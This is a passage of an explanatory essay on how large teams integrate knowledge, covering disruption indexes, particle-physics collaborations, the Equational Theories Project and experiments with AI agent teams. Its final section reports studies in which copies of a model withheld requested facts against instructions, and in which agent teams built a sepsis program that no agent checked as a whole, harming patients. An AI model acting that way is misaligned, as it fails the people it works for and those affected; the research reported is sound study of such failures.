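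Under 1D, disruption increases with team size, from an average of 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase appears in all four broad scientific domains that Huang and Xie examined and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

They tested both measures on papers that experts had identified as breakthroughs. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

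| Breakthrough papers | Number | Standard index | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The standard index ranks most of *Science*'s breakthroughs below ordinary papers. Huang and Xie checked that reference counts alone cannot explain 1D's success. A more obvious rival explanation is the number of citations, since prize-winning papers usually have many.

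1D tends to be higher for highly cited papers. Suppose 1,000 papers cite P, and 100 papers cite one of its references. Even if all of those 100 also cite P, the score for that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.80. A highly cited paper therefore gets a high score for most of its references, however closely it followed them. Larger teams get somewhat more citations, which could explain at least part of why 1D increases with team size.

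### The sodium condensate

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, with a paper from 1995 as their main example. That year Anderson and colleagues cooled rubidium atoms until they formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which atoms behave as a single quantum object. Davis and colleagues soon did the same with sodium and obtained a condensate more than a hundred times larger. The sodium work won a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics, but it extended the rubidium result rather than replacing it.

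The standard index gives the sodium paper a score of −0.55, which fits this history, but 1D gives it +0.61. The scores for four of the paper's 12 references in the database show why.

| What the sodium paper cites | Citations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, rubidium condensate | over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Bradley and colleagues, parallel work on lithium | over 2,000 | −0.04 |
| Petrich and colleagues, magnetic trap | about 350 | +0.89 |
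| Adams and colleagues, optical trap | about 150 | +0.96 |

Later authors usually cited the rubidium paper alongside the sodium paper, but they had little reason to cite the papers on traps. 1D counts all these references equally, so a few rarely cited papers on equipment outweigh the discovery that made the sodium result possible.

Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that weights references by their citations. For these four references, with rounded citation counts, the plain average is about +0.3 and the weighted average is about −0.3. The weighted version might therefore meet the objection, but all their reported results use equal weights. The most useful next test would be whether large teams still score higher with the weighted version.

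The sodium paper is one of many such cases. Lin, Yang and Wu examined 511 papers that won Nobel Prizes. The standard index gave 107 of them negative scores, and 1D gave positive scores to 106 of those 107. Those 106 positive scores are not necessarily wrong, since the papers were classified as developing only by the standard index. But 1D finds hardly any developing work among a century of Nobel Prizes, so it is not much use for telling developing papers from disruptive ones.

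They also dispute the test on breakthroughs. Nobel papers are common at both ends of the standard index, so one can identify them by how far their scores are from zero. Ignoring the sign raised the standard index's success from 0.78 to 0.89 in their sample, compared with 0.97 for 1D. About 60% of the gap between the two measures therefore came from the standard index's penalty on developing work, which can be just as important as disruptive work.

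Finally, they compared papers with equally long reference lists in a set of 9.4 million journal articles, with citations up to 2025. Among papers with 20 references, those by teams were more likely than those by solo authors to be in the bottom 5% of the standard index, which contains the papers that most strongly develop earlier work. The same was true at 30 and 40 references, especially for teams of ten or more. Unlike Huang and Xie's procedure, this comparison doesn't require deleting any data.

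The comparison is also narrower than the original claim. It covers lists of 20 to 40 entries, where Huang and Xie found the index to be nearly flat or already close to its lowest point, and leaves out the short lists, where they found the most distortion. And a team size that produces more strongly developing papers could also produce more strongly disruptive ones.

### Which objections have been answered

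| Objection | Answer so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 study did not hold the number of references constant. | The negative effect returns after about ten years with references controlled, and large teams still produce more strongly developing papers at 20, 30 and 40 references. | Huang and Xie get the opposite result by deleting references. Nobody has explained the difference. |
| Five-year windows miss the late recognition of small teams. | Huang and Xie find an advantage for large teams in every window. | That result may come from deleting references only from larger teams. |
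| The standard index ranks many breakthroughs below ordinary papers. | Many breakthroughs develop earlier work, and should score below zero. | 1D still recognizes Nobel papers better, perhaps because they have more citations. |
| 1D calls developing work disruptive. | The weighted version might correct this. | Its results for team size. |
| The effect of team size is very small. | Defenders have argued about its direction. | Its size. |

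Huang and Xie are right that comparing groups with different citation habits can create a false difference. Lin, Yang and Wu have the better argument about 1D. It is not a reliable way to distinguish disruptive from developing work until somebody tests the weighted version. There is fairly good evidence that large teams more often produce strongly developing work. Whether they are less disruptive on average depends on how one treats the references, and the difference is probably small either way.

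### Would a low score mean poor integration?

Even if the 2019 result is entirely correct, it does not follow that large teams fail to integrate what their members know. The sodium paper scores below zero because later physicists needed both the sodium and the rubidium results and cited both, not because the sodium team failed at anything.

A team that successfully integrates existing knowledge can lower its score by doing so. Suppose ten specialists combine findings from ten fields and explain the result so clearly that readers go on to use the original findings too. Those readers cite both the new paper and its sources, which increases N_B. If readers instead find the new paper so complete that they never look at the sources, they cite only the new paper, which increases N_F. The score is negative in the first case and positive in the second, although the team integrated the findings equally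 well in both.

Large teams may also be less disruptive because of the problems they choose, whatever their coordination costs. In the 2017 version of their study, Wu and colleagues examined papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders. Small teams with such grants developed existing work just as much as large teams did. These small teams had as few communication channels as any others of their size, so coordination costs can't be the reason. Perhaps reviewers prefer safe proposals, or scientists stick to what they promised. Large teams nearly always need grants, and may be cautious for the same reasons.

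Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, analyzed 29 million articles and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors had higher disruption scores. Disruption also fell less with team size when teams had many beginners, so large teams of this kind scored close to small ones. If coordination costs caused the drop, we would expect it to be steeper in these teams, because newcomers need training and don't yet know whom to ask. But Kamal and Baten also found that beginners cite less popular work, which alone can raise a paper's score on the standard index they used, because fewer later papers will cite those references. They found the same pattern in a separate measure of how unusual a paper's combination of sources is, so the index probably doesn't explain all of it.

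Citation indexes don't measure coordination costs. Two teams of ten can publish papers with identical citation records even if one team spent a tenth of its time in meetings and the other spent half. Citation records also can't show whether the ten authors on a team could explain each other's sections.

One result in the 2017 version is a closer measure of integration than the disruption scores. Wu and colleagues looked at how often papers cited journals that scientists rarely cite together. Larger teams did this more, as one would expect if each member brings a different field, but the advantage stopped growing at eight to ten members and then reversed. The largest teams made fewer unusual combinations than solo authors. Wu and colleagues conclude that a published paper is more likely to combine distant ideas when a few people know both of them than when the knowledge is spread across many.

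We would expect this if explaining ideas to colleagues takes a lot of effort. It also agrees with the finding on NSF projects that adding members helps less when a group spans many disciplines. However, large teams may make fewer unusual combinations because their projects need fewer. Also, a reference list shows which works the authors cited, not which ones anyone on the team understood.

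## Particle physics and the Equational Theories Project

A collaboration's internal procedures are slightly better evidence than citation records of what its members understand, because the procedures determine who has to read, question and defend a result before publication.

ATLAS and CMS are collaborations of thousands of physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each built and runs a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons at almost the speed of light. Their joint paper, *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015), has more than 5,000 authors and puts the mass of the Higgs boson at about 125 GeV, or 133 times the mass of a proton.

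A group of 5,000 people has about 12.5 million communication channels. Using each one for an hour a week would take more than 60 times the hours its members work, so the physicists must have found a way to leave almost all of them unused.

### How physicists divide a detector

*A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes three main kinds of group in ATLAS. Projects look after parts of the detector. Activities provide what everybody needs, such as computing and the trigger, which decides almost instantly which collisions to record. Working groups analyze the data, either to study a kind of physics or to find out how well the detector measures particular particles. Coordinators called conveners lead these groups, typically for two years.

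This makes the work modular. A physicist who studies Higgs bosons that decay into photons needs to know the energy of each photon and how uncertain it is, but not how her colleagues keep the liquid argon in the photon detector cold.

A fault in a shared part can still affect one group and hardly matter to the others. ATLAS e-News described such a case in 2010, when physicists comparing a simulation with real data noticed that the simulation was missing a small piece. The effect would have been small for most analyses, but it was significant for theirs because they were studying particles of unusually low energy. Three colleagues fixed the problem and remade the simulation. Somebody had to know enough about both the analysis and the simulation to notice the problem, so modular work still depended on a few people who understood more than one part.

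### How a result passes review

CMS described its procedure in 2011, when it had more than 2,000 physicists.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The conveners of a working group decide whether an analysis should go ahead. It then enters a database that every member can search. |
| Pre-approval | Members have at least a week to read the analysis before an author presents it to them. |
| Committee review | A committee, usually of three people, questions the authors. |
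| Approval | The authors freeze their documentation two weeks before a second talk. After further questions, the committee approves the analysis or asks for more work. |
| Collaboration-wide review | Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on its text and its physics. |
| Final reading | The committee, the authors and others go through the whole paper before it goes to a journal. |

ATLAS does much the same. An editorial board follows each analysis, and the whole collaboration receives the draft twice.

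Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* describes how one analysis went through these steps. Hannsjörg Weber and colleagues at Fermilab and the University of California, San Diego, searched for collisions that produce three heavy particles called W bosons. Their first search wasn't sensitive enough, so they widened it to include Z bosons. Groups from three other institutions joined them, and two of these brought students who specialized in machine learning. The work took three years, and then intense review took about four months.

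The most useful comments in the last round came from colleagues who were not experts in that kind of physics. They pointed out that readers could misinterpret the results in a way nobody on the team had considered. This exchange is better evidence of integration than the publication itself, because the team had to make its result clear to physicists outside its specialty.

Other reviews take longer. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) gives a range of months or even years. ATLAS (2020) acknowledged that approval can take longer than a student or postdoc stays in the collaboration, and that long reviews of unfamiliar methods may discourage people from trying them. The reading periods can be short. At ALICE, another experiment at the collider, the second round of collaboration review lasts a week plus time for revisions (ALICE, 2021).

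CMS asks some institutions to review particular papers rather than having every member read every paper. It went from its 899th paper to its 1,000th in about 15 months, or roughly 80 a year. If each of its 3,000 or so members spent two hours on every paper, each would spend 160 hours a year reading, or four working weeks. According to CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*, the CMS team at CERN gets a review request every four to six weeks, which at 80 papers a year is one paper in every six to nine. Two volunteers collect comments, and the group discusses the paper at one of its meetings.

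Particle physicists also share a standard for announcing a discovery, so rival teams don't have to negotiate a threshold for each result. The chance that random fluctuations alone would produce a signal at least as strong as the one observed must be below about 1 in 3.5 million. But this standard doesn't protect against systematic errors, such as an unnoticed fault in the detector, which can make a false signal look as strong as a real one. People have to understand how the measurement works to find these errors.

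### Who can answer for the whole

The ATLAS spokesperson, who heads the collaboration, is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of its results and gives each paper a final review. At CMS, the chair of the publications committee sees every paper before it goes to a journal. Someone is therefore responsible for each paper, but that person could not explain every calibration and line of code behind it.

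All members of ATLAS sign its physics papers, in alphabetical order, because each result depends on the people who built and calibrated the detector and wrote the software, as well as those who did the final analysis. An author's name therefore shows that the person contributed to the experiment, but gives little indication of how much of the paper they understand.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed experiments at CERN for years, including ATLAS while physicists were still designing it. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) she described a constant flow of meetings and status reports through which groups learned what the others had found. She concluded that it made more sense to credit the knowledge to the experiment as a whole than to any one physicist. The philosopher Ronald Giere agreed that people and machines produced the result together, but denied that this created a collective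 mind that knew it. Knorr Cetina's fieldwork suggests that physicists who divided the work still had to do a great deal of coordination, though she did not measure how the amount of coordination grew with the number of members.

### Reasons that no member holds alone

The philosopher John Hardwig had raised the same question about a much smaller team. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) examined a physics paper with 99 authors on particles containing charm quarks. One author, William Bugg, told him how the team had worked. It spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different regions then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 charm events. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on its third of the analysis.

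Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. A few people wrote the draft, and the team then met to argue about the substance.

Hardwig reduced the situation to a chain of five people. In terms of a detector, it might look like this:

- A knows that the calibration is right.
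- B knows how many false signals to expect.
- C trusts A about the calibration, and knows that if it is right, the measured energies are right.
- D trusts B and C, and knows that their two results together imply that a new particle exists.
- E trusts D.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence. Hardwig saw two ways to avoid the conclusion that nobody knows the particle exists. The first is to say that D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The second is to say that only the group knows it, so its members may say "we know" but not "I know". The second option keeps the idea that knowing something requires understanding it, but it means that the knower is a group rather than a person.

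Two earlier writers had suggested how a community could hold such knowledge without anyone surveying the whole. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared research to a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces into a separate room, few of the pieces in any room will fit together. The helpers do much better if they work in sight of one another and respond whenever someone places a piece.

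Scientists can't follow all of science, but Polanyi (1962) argued in *The Republic of Science* that they don't need to. Each can judge some work just outside their own specialty, and these areas overlap, so chains of overlapping specialties connect astronomy to medicine. Together, scientists form a scientific opinion "not held by any single human mind".

This arrangement needs few channels. If each of 5,000 specialists overlaps with ten others, there are 25,000 channels instead of the 12.5 million needed to connect every pair, and doubling the number of specialists only doubles the number of channels. But knowledge may then have to pass through many people, and small losses at each step compound.

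Polanyi was also mainly explaining how scientists agree on the merit of each other's work, which takes less than understanding it. A biologist may recognize a competent statistical analysis without being able to repeat it. Polanyi also thought that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill, which only partly fits ATLAS and CMS. Weber's team chose its own question but needed approval at every stage.

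In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed the fish-scale model of omniscience, in which narrow specialties overlap their neighbors like fish scales and together cover the whole. University departments get in the way because they train everyone in the same core subjects, so specialties cluster in the middle of each discipline and leave gaps between disciplines. Hodgson (2022) explains in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge* that Campbell wanted focused specialties that cross these boundaries, not for everyone to become interdisciplinary in general. On this view, a group of biologists and statisticians may gain more from one person who works on a problem between the two fields than from another expert in either.

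### Whether trust can amount to understanding

One objection is that trusting an expert is not understanding. E in Hardwig's chain cannot explain why the particle exists, find a mistake in the evidence or say whether the result would hold under other conditions. A collaboration made up only of people like E would not understand the result, however many members it had.

The best reply is that the other four can give a complete explanation together. A and B have the evidence, C understands the step from calibration to energies, and D understands the step from there to the particle. If somebody asks why the particle exists, each of them can answer the part they understand, and the others know whom to ask because they trust one another. In this sense the group has usable understanding even though no member does.

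The reply works only if somebody understands every step, the others can find that person, and C means the same thing by "right" as A does. The third condition is the one most likely to fail without anyone noticing. ATLAS found in 2010 that a simulation can be right enough for most analyses but wrong for one that deals with low-energy particles. Overlapping specialties help because someone who knows both fields can notice the mismatch.

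Teams also lose this kind of understanding when people leave. Particle physicists partly guard against this by having a new student repeat a departing student's analysis with the same data and software. The exercise teaches the new student how the analysis works and exposes simple mistakes, but a flawed method will produce the same flawed result.

The reviews at CMS partly test whether a group can explain its work, since hundreds of colleagues may question the authors, who must respond. But nobody has picked numbers at random from a 3,000-author paper and timed how long the collaboration takes to explain each one.

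### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

Particle physicists need months of human review partly because no computer can certify that an experiment is right. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to find out what large groups could do in mathematics, where a computer can check their proofs.

The project concerned one of the simplest structures in algebra, the magma, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members to give a member of the set. If the rule is written as ◇, the commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use ◇ at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the participants wanted to know whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

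The game of rock, paper, scissors answers one of the Equational Theories Project's questions, whether the commutative law implies the associative law. Let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays against y, and let x ◇ x = x. The order of the players doesn't matter, so the commutative law holds. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock. The associative law fails, so the commutative law does not imply it.

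*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had answered all 22 million questions by April 14, 2025. About 37% of the implications are true. More than 50 people contributed, and 34 of them are authors of the paper.

The Equational Theories Project did not need 22 million separate proofs, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A single magma can also refute many implications at once. One that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications. A computer search through all magmas with up to four members found 524 that together refuted more than 13 million. Proving 10,657 implications and refuting 586,925 others was enough to settle the rest.

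Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, could quickly prove the true implications, but about two dozen of the false ones each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months to settle, and its proof has just over 4,000 lines of code from multiple contributors.

### How strangers could rely on each other's proofs

Mathematicians usually work in groups of fewer than ten, where members know each other and check each other's arguments. In a group of 50, each member would have 49 other people's work to check. Earlier online projects called Polymath let anyone work on mathematical problems, but human moderators had to review and combine the contributions.

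Tao's project instead required participants to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A contributor first discussed an idea in a public chat, then claimed a task by leaving a comment, and software prevented anyone else from claiming it. When the contributor submitted a proof, the software ran Lean and further checks, and maintainers reviewed the proof before adding it to the shared collection. In a previous project, Tao had kept the list of tasks and claims by hand.

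Contributors could therefore rely on a stranger's theorem without reading the proof. Bolan and colleagues found this necessary because many of the participants' informal proofs contained serious errors. For checking, each of the 50 contributors had to work with the shared collection rather than with 49 colleagues.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check that the statement is the one people meant. If a participant mistyped one of the 4,694 laws, Lean would accept a correct proof about the wrong law. The programs that derived the full set of 22 million answers from the roughly 600,000 in Lean ran outside Lean. People therefore had to review both the definitions and these programs.

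The maintainers did that work. They needed a reasonable grasp of both the mathematics and the software, and spent most of their time organizing and helping others. At first there were too few of them, which hindered review and led to choices that were hard to undo. For example, participants developed a theory that Lean's mathematical library already contained, and by the time they noticed, replacing it was no longer worth the trouble. The project removed much of the need for contributors to coordinate with each other, but it still depended on a small group with an overview of the whole project.

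### What the participants came to understand

The completed collection lets anyone look up whether one law implies another and find the theorems behind the answer. The project did best at two of the three parts of usable understanding, checking results and making them available to apply. Other researchers have started to use the results. *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on computer-certified reasoning about equations, cites both the project and tests of a theorem prover on the project's problems.

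In the Equational Theories Project, a coauthor could concentrate on one technique and a small set of implications without understanding anyone else's contribution, which Bolan and colleagues count among the reasons for their success. A shared document they call the blueprint is the only complete record of the techniques, and they don't report how many people could explain all of it.

They also suspect that they understood less because they worked quickly. By using automated provers early, they may have missed more interesting, human-readable proofs. The opposite happened with law 854, where they developed a sophisticated theory to settle questions about the law before finding finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary. They would never have developed it if they had found the counterexamples first.

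In other cases the answers came with new ideas. All known proofs that one law forces a magma to have only a single member had relied on computers, and participants rewrote one of these proofs so that people could follow it. They also discovered a family of magmas whose finite examples always seemed to have n² or 2n² members, though they could not prove this.

In a side experiment, participants trained a small neural network on 60% of the implications, and it predicted whether the held-out ones were true with 99.7% accuracy. When trained on only 0.1%, it still reached 92.2%. The participants had not established what patterns the network relied on, so they could use it to judge quickly which implications were probably true, but not to explain why.

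### What kept the channels few

Dividing the work into modules reduced the number of people each member had to consult. An ATLAS analyst could use calibrated energies, and an algebraist could pick one implication, without following the rest of the project. This stopped helping when a problem crossed module boundaries, as with the faulty simulation, or could not easily be split, as with the hardest implication.

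The Equational Theories Project had a shared goal, which reduced discussion about what to do next. The project displayed how many implications remained open, so a newcomer could find a useful task without asking for a plan. In particle physics the goals are broader, and the working groups' conveners decide which analyses to pursue.

The two cases differ most in how far a standard test of correctness reduced the need for members to check each other's work. Lean can check a stranger's proof automatically. Particle physicists share a threshold for a discovery, but they need people to judge whether the measurement behind it is sound. Adding contributors should therefore increase the checking much more slowly in a project like Tao's than in particle physics, at least until the maintainers become the bottleneck.

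Neither case shows how often these conditions would be enough elsewhere. Tao's team chose its problem because it suited a large group, and most of the work required only a general familiarity with abstract algebra. Particle physicists share years of training and a detector that none of them could build alone. Without a comparison to similar groups that lacked one of the conditions, we can't tell how much each contributed. Even with all three in place, Tao's team had not determined whether law 677 implies law 255 for finite magmas when Bolan and colleagues published, despite extensive efforts.

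## Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A developer can run many copies and let them exchange messages. The copies then have to divide the work, report what they find and combine their results, as teams of physicists and programmers do. If this coordination took no extra work, a hundred times as many copies could produce a hundred times as much for people to understand. The more work it takes, the less human experts have to keep up with.

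Most experiments on agent teams measure how well they complete tasks. They don't test whether anybody, human or AI, could explain the combined result.

### The argument from copying

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI workers will have collective advantages that don't depend on how clever each one is. A company that wants more good engineers has to find, hire and train them. With human-level AI, it could copy its best engineer, including skills and tacit knowledge. It could spread the cost of a very deep education across thousands of copies, and it could copy whole teams that already work well together. Patel also expects a central model to absorb what its copies learn, and the copies to exchange internal representations directly instead of using language. He is only 25% sure that this picture of future firms is roughly right.

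Copying agents would remove one cause of Brooks's law, the time spent training newcomers. If the two newcomers in Brooks's example of a late project were copies of existing members, they could start at once instead of training for a month. The five workers would then finish the remaining nine person-months of work in 1.8 months, just inside the two months left before the deadline. Even if each extra communication channel took an hour a week, they would have about 0.65 person-months left to redivide the work.

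Copies would still need to communicate, however. Two copies know the same things at the moment of copying, but if one then spends a day on the database and the other on the website, each has to find out what the other changed. Patel's idea of merging is meant to solve this. The agents in the experiments described here mostly relied on written messages and shared files, which omit much of what each agent has learned.

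Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from Hayek's argument that no single mind can hold an economy's scattered knowledge. They argue that AI weakens it in two ways, by turning local know-how into data that a company can transfer and by increasing how much a central decision-maker can process. In their model, headquarters can handle *K* of a firm's *N* local units at a time. Central control is sure to be more efficient if

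λ > (*N*/*K*) · (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which central direction multiplies the value of a local manager's effort, and α is the share of the undirected value that the manager could produce alone. With 100 units and an α of 0.2, λ has to be about 12 if headquarters can handle only ten units, but only about 1.2 if AI lets headquarters handle all 100.

This supports putting more decisions in one place, but it doesn't show that thousands of agents can coordinate easily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which a single agent did better than a team of agents. Their evidence is also more about using knowledge than explaining it. For example, in the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each store should mix dough and hand out free samples. Store managers carried out the plan and didn't need to understand it.

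### One budget, several agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers were simply put together, agents whose work was assigned and checked by a central agent, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. Anthropic withdrew one model partway through the study, which left 260 configurations.

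The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's to 70.0% worse. The table shows the average success rate of one agent, and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did relative to that rate.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
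| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |

A financial question is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while others study the news and the firm's operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is hard to divide, because an agent has to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object in that order. The teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could see both, and only the third agent did necessary work. Brooks made the same point about tasks that must be done in sequence.

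Every team had the same total budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The equal budgets isolate the effect of organization. But a developer who runs more copies of an agent usually pays for more computing too, and the experiment doesn't show how teams would perform with a larger budget.

Coordination used up much of the fixed budget. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning or replying, a debating team took 26 and the hybrid took 44. Kim and colleagues fit a curve in which turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. This is close to the growth in communication channels, which increase as the square of the number of agents. But the curve was fitted to averages for a few kinds of team, and teams of three took anywhere from 11 to 26 turns depending on how they worked.

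Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping on tasks that a single agent already completes more than about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and the team still has to coordinate. The averages in the table fit this only loosely. Some teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where one agent succeeded 63% of the time, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded 34% of the time. Because they had only six sets of tasks, they treat the interaction behind the threshold as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect.

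Their statistical model picks the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that were not used to fit it, but it predicts success rates only modestly well, with an R² of 0.373. A version that includes only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little to the prediction.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams amplified errors 17.2 times without central checking and 4.4 times with it. They estimated these figures from the agents' transcripts, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Failure rates differed far less. Single agents failed at 53% of tasks, centrally checked teams at 54%, and teams of independent agents, which had no central checking, at 63%, or about 1.2 times the single-agent rate.

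Developers have since replaced the strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models complete more of the study's tasks alone, so a team should add less. But developers also give these models much longer tasks, which may have more work to divide among agents.

### Beyond a handful of agents

The main comparison used at most four agents. In a side test with two Google models and up to nine agents, the weaker model did best with seven, and the stronger one did best with fewer than seven when its copies debated.

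Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that performance rose and then fell as teams grew from one to eight copies of a model, though small models did not benefit from teams at all. The copies took turns discussing exam questions, and each could read everything the others had written. Since a long conversation alone can confuse a model, Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that made every conversation equally long. One model's score in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the drop from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. The rise and fall is more credible because it appeared in several subjects, but the exact team size at which performance peaked is unreliable.

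Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested Brooks's law directly in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the optimum. That is an odd definition, because total tokens kept rising with team size and the measure leaves out the quality of the application. Tokens per agent can fall because more agents share a fixed amount of work, such as writing the specification. The rise beyond eight is more informative, since it means that each added agent increased total tokens by more than the previous average per agent.

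Wu, Liang and Hu modeled a team of AI agents on Brooks's surgical team, with specialized roles, a coordinator and few direct conversations between specialists. The team produced work competitive in quality with that of other agent systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer.

Limiting which agents communicate with each other may allow much larger teams. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qian and colleagues had each agent pass information only to certain others. As they increased the number of agents to hundreds or thousands, performance rose along an S-shaped curve and leveled off. These teams were still smaller than the group of about 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof.

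### When copies withhold information

Patel expects that AI firms won't have employees who pursue goals other than the firm's. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested something close to this with ten copies of one model. Each copy had tasks that required facts held by the others. The copies lost nothing by sharing facts, and they were instructed to cooperate and maximize the group's revenue. A public directory listed who held each fact, so the copies knew from the start whom to ask, which human colleagues take time to learn.

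With perfect cooperation, a team could complete about 204 tasks. Teams of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, and teams of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini completed 6%. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, while teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across the eight models tested, general ability did not predict how well a team did.

To find out why teams fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange. Teams of o3 reached 95% of the maximum when software answered every request, but 15% when software made the requests and the agents only had to answer them. The o3 agents could do the task but often withheld facts that others had asked for. Small payments for sharing improved cooperation in such teams, while explicit instructions on what to request and when to submit helped models that had trouble with the task itself.

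In hidden profile experiments, people failed to mention facts that their colleagues didn't know to ask for. The copies of o3 failed to share facts even when asked, under conditions designed to make sharing easy. Being copies of each other did not make these agents cooperate, though newer models may well do better.

### Nobody checks the whole program

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied what happens when agents cooperate but each has only one part of a job. They asked either a single Claude agent or a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28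 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 patients, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with two other recent models, and five points or less with the remaining two.

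Another AI model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams. Adjusting for the three behaviors in a mediation analysis, the method Cummings and Kiesler used for universities, shrank the difference to 4 points. The behaviors therefore account for 84% of the difference, if the relationship is causal.

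Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. It resembles the effort lost when people pull a rope together, although the agents were mostly following instructions. Keeping to one's own module is good practice, but someone also has to check whether the modules together do what they should.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Brooks gave his architect a similar role. Srinivasan and colleagues changed who was responsible while keeping the task the same, so their evidence on what helps is stronger than a comparison of existing teams would be.

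The result is less clear for the second program, which recommended news articles. Teams again did worse on safety, by 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. But the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were versions of Claude. The sepsis score also reflects a choice between two goals, so a team with a low score may still have been able to write a better program.

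This failure can leave integration to the people who receive the work. If no agent has run the complete program, its users have to find out how the parts behave together, which adds to the effort of supervising agents.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A second opinion is worth little if it comes from someone who thinks exactly like the first person. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. It converts *N* agents whose answers are correlated into an equivalent number of independent ones:

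effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if the agents' answers are independent and 1 if they always agree. At a correlation of 0.1, 30 agents count as 7.7 independent agents, and no team can count as more than ten. At 0.5, 30 agents count as 1.9, and the limit is two.

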